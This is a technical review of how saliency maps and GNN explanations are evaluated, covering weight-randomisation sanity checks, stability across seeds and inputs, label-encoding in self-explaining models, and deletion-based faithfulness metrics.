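Whether gradient times input and Integrated Gradients appear to respond to randomised weights depends on how one compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar. When the signs of the scores were included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near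 zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random. In its image experiments, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

The label test gave similar results. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

### Why some maps look like edge detectors

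An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues used a one-layer network to trace this resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks.

A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Suppose the network slides a filter with the arbitrary weights 2 and −1 along a row of pixels, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. For the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the filter gives 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5, so only the −3, at the edge, is set to zero. The gradients of the four inner pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1, so the two pixels beside the jump in brightness stand out, although the network has learned nothing. Inner pixels within a uniform region have the same gradient because they have the same pattern of active and inactive neurons around them.

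In MNIST images the background pixels are zero, so gradient times input gives them a score of zero whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients multiplied by a picture of a 3 still show a 3. Viewers expect a good explanation to show the object's outline, so looking at the maps does not reveal that the outline comes from the input.

### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the randomization test depends on the task as well as the saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct both for a trained network and for a random one that responds to any bright shape. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, which raises the same difficulty.

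They therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's map covered the relevant photograph, while a random network's map covered both.

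These are example maps rather than measured similarities, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. For ordinary photographs of one central object, though, a guided backpropagation map of the object still does not show whether the network has learned anything.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in the test that randomizes the model's weights, but they clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs parts of the picture and measures the effect on the prediction.

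Part of the trouble lies in measuring the change. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is negligible, a covariance of 0.4 gives a factor of 0.4, and two maps of unrelated noise give 0. A low similarity counts as a good result, so pure noise does best of all. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, and some of their success in the test may come from that.

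Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a model from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score before and after. When the researchers randomised all but the lower layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, the relevance maps retained much of their structure. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were significantly correlated, so the model had partly stayed the same and its explanation should have too.

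This argument applies only while some trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when no trained weights remained. The weight test can therefore still show that a map ignores training in a particular setting, but the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods. Later work repeats the original verdict without these qualifications. Elangovan and Ting (2026), for example, describe guided backpropagation as an edge detector independent of the model and its training data in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*.

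### Untrained models of text and graphs

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) used untrained models to test explanation methods for text classifiers. The methods failed the test because their scores for an untrained classifier were more faithful than random scores. This criterion seems too strict, because an untrained classifier still turns words into an output, and a method that finds the words with the most effect on that output has described the classifier correctly. Giving trained and untrained models the same explanation is a more serious failure.

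The weight test applies to GNNs unchanged, but so does a version of Binder and colleagues' objection. In a GNN with two rounds of message passing, an edge three steps away from a node cannot affect its prediction, whatever the weights. An explainer that correctly scores all such edges zero will produce similar explanations for a trained GNN and one with random weights, especially in a large graph. A fair comparison would leave those edges out.

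Graph studies, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues, have also compared explanations with random scores rather than with explanations of random networks. *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (2024) did this for a group of GNNs that detect cerebral palsy. Changing the nodes that Grad-CAM scored highly moved the prediction significantly more than changing nodes picked by random scores. The same was true of class activation mapping (CAM), a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM that uses the classifier's weights instead of gradients. Beating random scores shows that an explanation contains some information about the GNN, but testing whether that information depends on training requires randomising the GNN.

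### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, extends this reasoning to every method for interpreting neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

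The paper proposes treating "this result could come from a random network" as a null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, applies the same method to $B$ networks with random weights, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

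The paper demonstrates the test with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal states. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, recognised the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the randomised copies. A random network passes on information that is already in the words, so a probe that beats chance does not show that training created the information it detects.

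For saliency maps and other input scores, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions. This measure has the same drawback as the test of untrained text classifiers. In a linear model, gradient times input predicts exactly what happens when any one input is set to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. Every random network would therefore get the same correlation as the trained one, and $p$ would be 1 even though the method had made no mistakes. Comparing the maps themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

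The paper also separates four failures that researchers often lump together as "fragility". The examples here come from input attribution.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, the data or the settings | Two runs of one method highlight different regions |
| Misspecification | Even the best permitted explanation fits badly | Separate edge scores for two paths that matter only together |
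| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A picture of two dogs, either of which is enough for "dog" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | A chart of attention weights presented as the reasons for an answer |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these, because better estimates of uncertainty do not remove it. Its example is a tiny network that copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to zero. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output for every input. A preference for small explanations rules out keeping both but leaves A and B tied. Swapping them does not change the network, so no impartial preference can choose between them.

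More varied experiments distinguish between the explanations. If a researcher forces B to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation with only A predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. When those experiments haven't been done, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

A score with a fixed definition is not ambiguous in itself. For example, a model has exactly one gradient at almost every input. The ambiguity arises when someone interprets the score as the reason for the model's answer.

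### Is the highlighted region just noise?

A map can also highlight random fluctuations in the input. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) developed a significance test for this in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*. They mainly apply it to a GNN that classifies one-second recordings of brain activity. Each recording becomes a graph of 280 nodes, one for each of 28 sensors in each of 10 time segments. CAM gives every node a score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The test compares the average signal in nodes scoring above 0.7 with the average in nodes scoring 0.3 or less.

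An ordinary test gives too many false alarms here because it uses the same data to choose the nodes and to test them. Noise that happens to produce a strong signal may also get high saliency scores. A single draw of standard normal noise exceeds 1.64 only 5% of the time, but the largest of 20 draws exceeds it 64% of the time. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed difference only with differences from other possible data for which the map would have selected the same nodes. In a ReLU network, CAM scores are piecewise linear, so an algorithm can find those data exactly by searching along a single line.

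In each of several settings, Nishino and colleagues tested 1,000 artificial graphs without any real signal, at a significance level of 5%. The ordinary test gave false alarms more than 5% of the time, while the selective test kept to the 5% level. A standard correction for all $3^n$ ways of sorting $n$ nodes into high, low and neither gave almost no false alarms but missed more real signals. In the brain recordings, the ordinary test tended to give small p-values even where no response to a stimulus was expected. In the examples, the selective test gave large p-values for such recordings and small ones for recordings with a response. Shiraishi and colleagues had applied selective inference to the attention maps of vision transformers in 2024.

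A small p-value means that the highlighted nodes carry a different average signal from the others, not that the GNN relied on them. The guarantee does not depend on how the GNN was trained, so it also holds for an untrained one. A perfectly faithful map could also fail the test if the GNN recognised a rhythm whose ups and downs cancel out in the average.

### Different explanations of the same computation

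If an explanation changes while the model and the input stay the same, the instability comes from the explainer. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two different heatmaps that LIME produced for one image. LIME hides random parts of the image, different ones in each run, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. GNNExplainer's explanations can also vary between runs because it starts from random values.

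Gan and colleagues propose reporting how certain each score is. They make several copies of the input with random noise added, explain each one, and count how often a pixel's score exceeds a threshold. If the pixel's median score were no higher than the threshold, its score in each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it. The chance of that happening in at least 9 of 10 copies would be about 1% at most, so a count of 9 is good evidence that the median is higher. In their tests on images and text, this approach made the explanations more stable. But the test only measures consistency, so an edge detector that ignored the model could easily pass it.

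Adding a constant to the input can change the explanation even when the method has no random element. Kindermans and colleagues, as summarised by Gan and colleagues, found that existing methods gave different explanations for networks that ought to have the same one. Suppose one network computes $2x$ for a pixel with brightness $x$, and a second receives $x + 1$ and computes $2(x + 1) - 2$. The constant cancels out, so both networks have the same output and the same slope for every picture. At a brightness of 0.3, gradient times input gives 0.6 for the first network and 2.6 for the second.

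Integrated Gradients also gives 0.6 and 2.6 if the baseline is 0 for both networks. If the user shifts the baseline along with the input, the method gives 0.6 for both. The zero point of a brightness scale is a convention, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the explainer and its settings.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues, also according to Gan and colleagues, found that changes to an input can greatly affect its explanation while leaving the prediction alone. People can also alter explanations deliberately. In either case, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation is wrong because the prediction did not change. But a model can reach the same output in a different way. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which passes on the larger of two inputs, and swap two nearly equal values:

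| Method | Input (0.51, 0.50) | Input (0.50, 0.51) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.51 and 0 | 0 and 0.51 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.26 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.26 |

The output is 0.51 in both cases. The gradient correctly reverses, because a tiny change to the smaller input has no effect. Integrated Gradients also reverses, because the larger input stays larger along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values hardly change, because either input alone would produce nearly the full output. SmoothGrad would also give the inputs similar scores if its noise were much larger than 0.01. Smoothing away the instability would remove correct information that someone needs to decide which input to adjust.

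Nishino and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found GNN explanations fragile under small changes to the graph. In the cerebral palsy study, CAM and Grad-CAM explanations changed significantly less than random ones did when the input changed slightly. This is weak evidence of stability, because random scores would not be expected to stay the same. Grad-CAM was more stable than CAM on one measure and less stable on two others, so the ranking of even these two closely related methods depended on the measure.

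### Retraining with another seed

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* also compared two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They gave almost the same predictions, but their explanations ranked the words differently.

Later text studies compared two rankings by taking the top-scoring quarter of each and dividing the number of units in both by the number in either. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. In one comparison of two equivalent models, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. Sentence scores were more stable than token scores in most settings, both across seeds and when the same calculation was repeated ten times, but they were less stable for some datasets and models. Part of the advantage may be due to chance, since the expected overlap between two random rankings is 0.25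 when the top quarter is one sentence out of four and about 0.15 when it is 10 tokens out of 40.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. Its method, ALTI, tracks how the layers mix information from different tokens, and it gave more similar explanations across the ten models than gradient methods did. That makes ALTI more stable but not necessarily more faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first quarter of the text would be perfectly stable whatever the model computed.

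Two models that agree on the test data may still use different evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", one model may rely mainly on "superb" and the other on "brilliant", and their explanations should then differ. For images, the plain gradient depends only on how the output varies with the pixels, so two networks with different gradients at an image must behave differently near that image.

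The argument is weaker for text because each model learns its own embeddings, so gradient scores can differ between two models that give the same answer for every possible text. When the scores for a word differ, deleting that word from both models' input is a better check. If only one model's output changes, the models differ in how they use the word.

### When a model explains its own explanation

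Self-explaining GNNs produce their own explanations, so errors in those explanations can't come from a separate explainer. These models give each edge a score between 0 and 1, weaken the edges accordingly, and predict from the resulting graph. If that graph preserves the evidence, running the model on it again should produce the same scores, but often it does not.

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined four such models on an artificial dataset with known explanations. The scores of important edges hardly changed on the second pass, but those of some unimportant edges changed a lot. The immediate cause is message passing. Weakening an edge changes the messages that reach nearby nodes, and the model calculates edge scores from those nodes' states.

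Tai and colleagues suggest that edges differ because training gives some of them a stable signal for or against importance, while the scores of the rest depend mostly on their surroundings. In one model, they varied the penalty on the size of the explanation. The important edges depended little on their surroundings when the penalty was weak. When it was strongest, the important edges depended on their surroundings at least as much as the unimportant edges did, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but correlations between changes in neighbouring scores do not directly show what signals the model has assigned.

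Their remedy lowers any score that changes between passes. If $m$ is an edge's first score and $\Delta$ is the size of the change, the new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\, m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.85 and then 0.25 drops to 0.34, while one that scores 0.80 and then 0.75 drops only to 0.76 and now ranks higher.

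The correction improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only about 4–6% to the computation. Results on a measure of faithfulness were mixed, so the gain is clearer for plausibility than for faithfulness.

### Stability rankings that depend on the method

Elangovan and Ting tested whether stability can be a property of a model. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. They kept the pretrained image layers fixed for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), then let some of those layers change for another ten.

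They compared each network's heatmaps from epochs 8 and 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. Their main measure was the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. They made the heatmaps with two relatives of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order gradients to weight the maps.

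| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call it a complete reversal. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A hospital or regulator that saw results from only one method could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which network has stable explanations in general.

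The experiment does not show which of the two methods is right. Fine-tuning changed the networks' weights and improved their performance, so some of the evidence they used probably changed too. A faithful heatmap would then have to change, even for images the network classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Without an independent measure of how much the networks changed, a high overlap could mean either that a network kept using the same evidence or that the heatmaps did not reflect the change.

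## Explanations that encode the answer instead of showing the evidence

In a self-explaining model, an extractor $e$ selects part of the input and a classifier $g$ predicts from the selection:

$$f(x) = g(e(x))$$

Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together to predict the label, so the extractor can learn to encode the label in its choice of which part of the input to select. It predicts the label from the whole input, then selects a different irrelevant part for each label. The classifier can then predict the label from which part was selected, without relying on what that part contains.

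*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of up to 100 red and blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Suppose the extractor selects the violet node for positive graphs and the green node for negative ones, and the classifier predicts "positive" from violet and "negative" from green. This model is always right, but its explanation for a positive graph is a node that every negative graph also contains.

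In a graph with three blue nodes and two red ones, turning one blue node red would switch the explanation from the violet node to the green node, although neither the violet nor the green node has changed. The opposite code would work equally well, so a second model with perfect accuracy could give the violet node as its reason for a negative label.

### Why training can favour an irrelevant node

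Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a code can be an optimal solution for five self-explaining GNNs, called GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the label.
- Every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class, like the green and violet nodes.
- The extractor gives each node one of only two scores, relevant or irrelevant.
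- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, there is an extractor that always selects the marker for the correct class. Paired with a classifier that translates markers into labels, it achieves the lowest expected loss the model can reach.

The proof checks each term of the loss. For SMGNN, the loss is

$$\text{classification loss} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|}\sum_{u} p_u + \frac{\lambda_2}{|V|}\sum_{u} H(p_u)$$

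where $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $H$ is entropy. The first term is zero because every prediction is correct and certain. One node has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, so the second term is $\lambda_1/|V|$, and only an empty explanation could make it smaller. The third term is zero because no score lies between 0 and 1.

In GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin, irrelevant nodes get a background score $r$ instead of 0, and each relevant node adds a penalty of $\lambda \log(1/r)$, so selecting a single node again gives the smallest penalty. CAL has no size penalty. It trains another classifier to guess uniformly from the unselected part, which the classifier can do by ignoring its input.

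The size penalty makes an explanation that shows the evidence score worse than one that encodes the answer. Marking all 30 blue nodes in a graph incurs 30 times the penalty of marking the violet node. A second theorem covers irrelevant subgraphs, which need not appear in every graph. Selecting them gives a loss no higher than selecting the true explanation, provided they are no larger.

Both theorems guarantee only that these solutions exist. Training may produce a different one, and the extractor has to be powerful enough to predict the label by itself.

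### Earlier cases in text and images

Yu, Chang and colleagues had described this problem in text classifiers years earlier, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), and called it degeneration. Their simplest example is a model that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. They also trained a 2016 model by Lei and colleagues to judge from beer reviews whether the beer looked good, with a penalty for selecting more than 20% of the words. It tended to select colour words, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of the reviews begin with the colour, so Yu and colleagues suspected that the part of the model that selects words was using some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. This example is only suggestive, because colour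 may be real evidence of how good a beer looks.

The measurements of the unselected words are stronger evidence. In one variant, the extractor also received a predicted label and selected about eight words per review. The model was 87.0% accurate, almost the same as a classifier with the full text (87.1%). A separate classifier trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random. The extractor had therefore left more of the evidence behind than random selection did.

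The remedy adds a third network that learns to predict the label from the leftover words, while the extractor learns to make those predictions fail. This reduced accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6% and the model's own accuracy to 85.3%. Azzolin and colleagues object that the remedy also rewards the extractor for including redundant words and words that merely co-occur with the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether trained text models encode their decisions in the positions of the words they select. They gave a separate network only the pattern of selected and unselected positions and had it predict the model's decision.

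| Model | Film reviews (guessing: 50%) | News topics (guessing: 25%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lei and colleagues | 69.1% | 41.4% |
| FRESH | 54.2% | 35.4% |

Simple counts from the selected text, such as the number of commas and capital letters, also predicted decisions better than the same counts from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this does not prove that the classifiers used these signals. An extractor that does not encode the answer could produce a similar pattern if, for example, the verdict tended to come at the end of positive reviews. The FRESH results also support this caution, because FRESH trains its extractor and classifier separately, which makes them less likely to develop a code.

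Their own proposal reverses the order, so the model first predicts from the full text, then selects some words and checks that it makes the same prediction from those words alone. The selection can no longer encode the answer for the classifier, because the model has already made its decision. This guarantees only that the selected words support the decision, not that they include everything that mattered.

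In the most extreme example, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (*Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021) trained L2X, a method that learns an extractor and a classifier together, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The classifier identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, but the extractor can encode the answer in the pixel's position by selecting a different one of the image's 784 pixels for each digit. They also proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, methods of this kind that penalize the number of selected features select at most one feature at their optimum.

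### A definition of encoding

These examples use different codes, so it helps to have a definition that does not depend on recognising a particular one. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one based on conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if the fact that the extractor selected those units helps predict the label even after their values are known. For a set of units $S$ with values $a$, this means

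$$P(y \mid x_S = a,\; \text{the extractor selected } S) \;\neq\; P(y \mid x_S = a)$$

If every graph has a violet node and half of all graphs are positive, the node's presence leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5. The extractor's selection of that node raises the probability to 1, so the explanation encodes the label. But if an extractor selects "superb" in every review that contains the word, the selection adds no information about the label beyond the word's presence.

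The definition also covers explanations that look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who is disappointed that a film about Iran is so short. The extractor predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran", which often accompanied negative labels in training, but it selects "disappointed" as the explanation. Suppose 70% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. If the extractor selects the word only after predicting "negative", and its predictions are usually correct, then well over 70% of the reviews for which it selects the word will be negative. A reader would see a reasonable explanation without learning that the prediction depended on "Iran".

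Jethani and colleagues describe a related case, in which an explanation omits a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for instance, the level of troponin in the blood might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. The extractor can leave troponin out of every explanation, although it matters for every patient, by selecting the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others. The classifier can then recover the troponin result from which test was selected.

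To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the features, each feature being kept with probability one half. A random selection doesn't encode the label, so EVAL-X has to predict from the feature values, and it could not identify a digit from one pixel. Azzolin and colleagues report that later work found ways to construct degenerate explanations that EVAL-X fails to detect. Puli and colleagues add a second model, which estimates how much the selection itself reveals about the label. They also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model.

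Neither approach carries over easily to graphs. If a graph has three blue nodes and two red ones, randomly removing two blue nodes leaves red in the majority. The training label is still "positive", so the evaluator would learn from contradictory examples.

### Tests that a green node can pass

Most faithfulness tests change the input in one particular way, and for each kind of change, some irrelevant explanations pass. The table shows four tests applied to the model that signals its answer with green and violet nodes. Fid− keeps only the explanation, and Fid+ removes it.

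| Test | Green node, negative graph | Violet node, positive graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | Passes | Fails |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | Passes | Passes |
| Delete edges outside the explanation | Passes | Passes |
| Replace the rest with the rest of another graph that has the same label | Passes | Passes |

The green node passes the first test only because a graph without red or blue nodes has no blue majority, so the model still predicts "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg's check has the same weakness because it also tests the selection alone. Both nodes pass the second test because the classifier needs them to read the code and is maximally uncertain without them. Any code would pass this way, so Azzolin and colleagues consider such tests unsuitable for finding the problem. Deleting edges doesn't help because the number of red and blue nodes stays the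 same, and neither does swapping in the rest of a graph with the same label, because that preserves the majority. Retraining a classifier on the selected parts would also fail, since it could learn the code.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation $R$ and tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges of the graph $G$:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

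Here $d$ measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation is sufficient, no combination should change the prediction. Take the graph with three blue and two red nodes again, with the violet node as its explanation. One combination keeps the violet node, one blue node and both red nodes. This changes the prediction to "negative", so EST rejects the explanation. For a model that only compares the number of blue and red nodes, the three blue nodes would pass as an explanation, because a combination can add at most two red nodes.

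With 20 nodes outside the explanation, there are more than a million combinations of nodes, so EST samples them at random instead of testing them all. It keeps each outside node, and then each remaining edge, with a probability of one half. Azzolin and colleagues ran the model on 50 samples per graph and rejected an explanation if any sample changed the prediction or left it close to undecided.

Random draws can miss a code. In a graph with 60 blue and 20 red nodes, the chance that a draw removes the blue majority is about 4 in a million, so 50 draws would almost never expose the violet node.

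Azzolin and colleagues compared the tests on accurate models whose explanations they knew were irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of explanations each test rejected, as a range across three models.

| Data | Fid− | Replacing the rest | EST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

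EST was the most consistent, but it missed about half of the bad explanations for red and blue nodes. For one model, raising the number of draws to 1,000 increased the share of these that it rejected to about 65%.

Because EST is this strict, it can reject faithful explanations. Deleting random atoms and bonds leaves fragments unlike any molecule the GNN has processed, and the GNN's output may change for that reason alone. EST uses the largest change, so one such change among 50 fragments is enough to reject the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust a misleading explanation than to reject a good one.

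EST and the test that replaces the rest of the graph were both checked for false alarms on explanations that contained everything relevant to the task. For red and blue nodes, EST rejected about 1% of these explanations and the other test rejected 76–93%. For digits, the rates were 1–7% and 35–86%. The check did not include molecules, where unfamiliar fragments are a greater concern.

EST also cannot detect superfluous material. An explanation that marks the entire graph always passes, since there is nothing left to remove.

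### What ordinary training produces

To see whether codes arise by themselves, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses and with settings that favoured small explanations. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and the theorem does not cover it. They divided each digit picture into small regions and made each region a node. In the film-review sentences, each word was a node, and every sentence also had separate nodes for a comma and a full stop.

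| Data | Model | Accuracy (%) | EST rejections (%) | Fid− rejections (%) | Typical explanation in the examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red or one blue node |
| | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | Violet node for negative, one blue node for positive |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet nodes for negative, nothing for positive |
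| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | Individual atoms |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | Individual atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |
| | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation for negative, stop words for positive |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |

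DIR is missing for digits and molecules because it did not learn those tasks well enough, with accuracies of 20.0% and 53.5%.

The green and violet nodes are the clearest failures, because they cannot carry evidence about the label. The punctuation in negative sentences is almost as clear, because Azzolin and colleagues gave all commas identical features, and did the same for full stops. The stop words that DIR marked in positive sentences, such as "and" and "it", are more ambiguous because their features came from a language model that had read the whole sentence, so they may have contained some of its sentiment.

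GSAT's explanations for red and blue nodes look more relevant but are also misleading. One red node does not show that red is at least as common as blue, so the model must have used other nodes that the explanation leaves out.

The molecules are the hardest case to judge, as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge. The marked atoms were often carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, which reveal little about mutagenicity on their own. But in the paper's examples from one GSAT run, most atoms scored about 0.84 or 0.85, and the threshold for inclusion was 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would have marked every atom. GSAT also passes low-scoring nodes to its classifier at reduced strength, so the classifier may have used evidence from the omitted atoms rather than an answer encoded in the marked ones. The explanation would be incomplete whether or not it encoded the answer, so a high EST rejection rate does not by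 itself prove encoding.

The settings also matter. For digits and molecules, SMGNN's penalties were 100 times as strong as in the researchers' standard setup. DIR kept 1% of the nodes in the red and blue graphs instead of 50%, and 10% of the words instead of 60%. This fits the theorem, in which a size penalty favors a one-node code over the actual evidence. But strong penalties can't fully explain the results, because GSAT used its standard settings throughout and still had high rejection rates for two kinds of data.

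Some models' explanations were rarely rejected. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and SMGNN marked words such as "worst", "tragic" and "preachy". GSAT's perfect result on sentences is much less informative because it marked every word. SMGNN had the highest rejection rate in the table for digits and one of the lowest for sentences, so a design that does well on one dataset may do badly on another.

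## Testing an explanation by removing what it highlights

Fid+ and Fid−, the two tests that the green node passes, are the graph versions of the most common test of faithfulness. If an explanation marks what a model used, deleting the marked part should change the prediction, and keeping only that part should preserve it. Image, text and graph researchers gave this test different names but ran into the same problem. A model can change its prediction because the altered input is unlike its training data, even if the removed part was irrelevant.

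### One test under three names

*RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves for images. The deletion curve plots the model's probability for a class as pixels disappear from the picture, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The insertion curve plots it as the same pixels appear, in the same order, on a blank picture. The score is the area under each curve, which lies between 0 and 1. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring units out of $n$, the areas are

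$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(T_k)$$

where $f(x \setminus T_k)$ is the probability without those units and $f(T_k)$ the probability with only those units.

For text, *ERASER* takes the set $r$ of highlighted words and subtracts:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

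When a method scores every word, *ERASER* calculates both numbers for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages them.

For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with explanations $r_i$, the formulas are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big[c(G_i) - c(G_i \setminus r_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big[c(G_i) - c(r_i)\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the GNN's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Some studies put the probability of a class in place of $c$, which turns Fid+ into average comprehensiveness and Fid− into average sufficiency.

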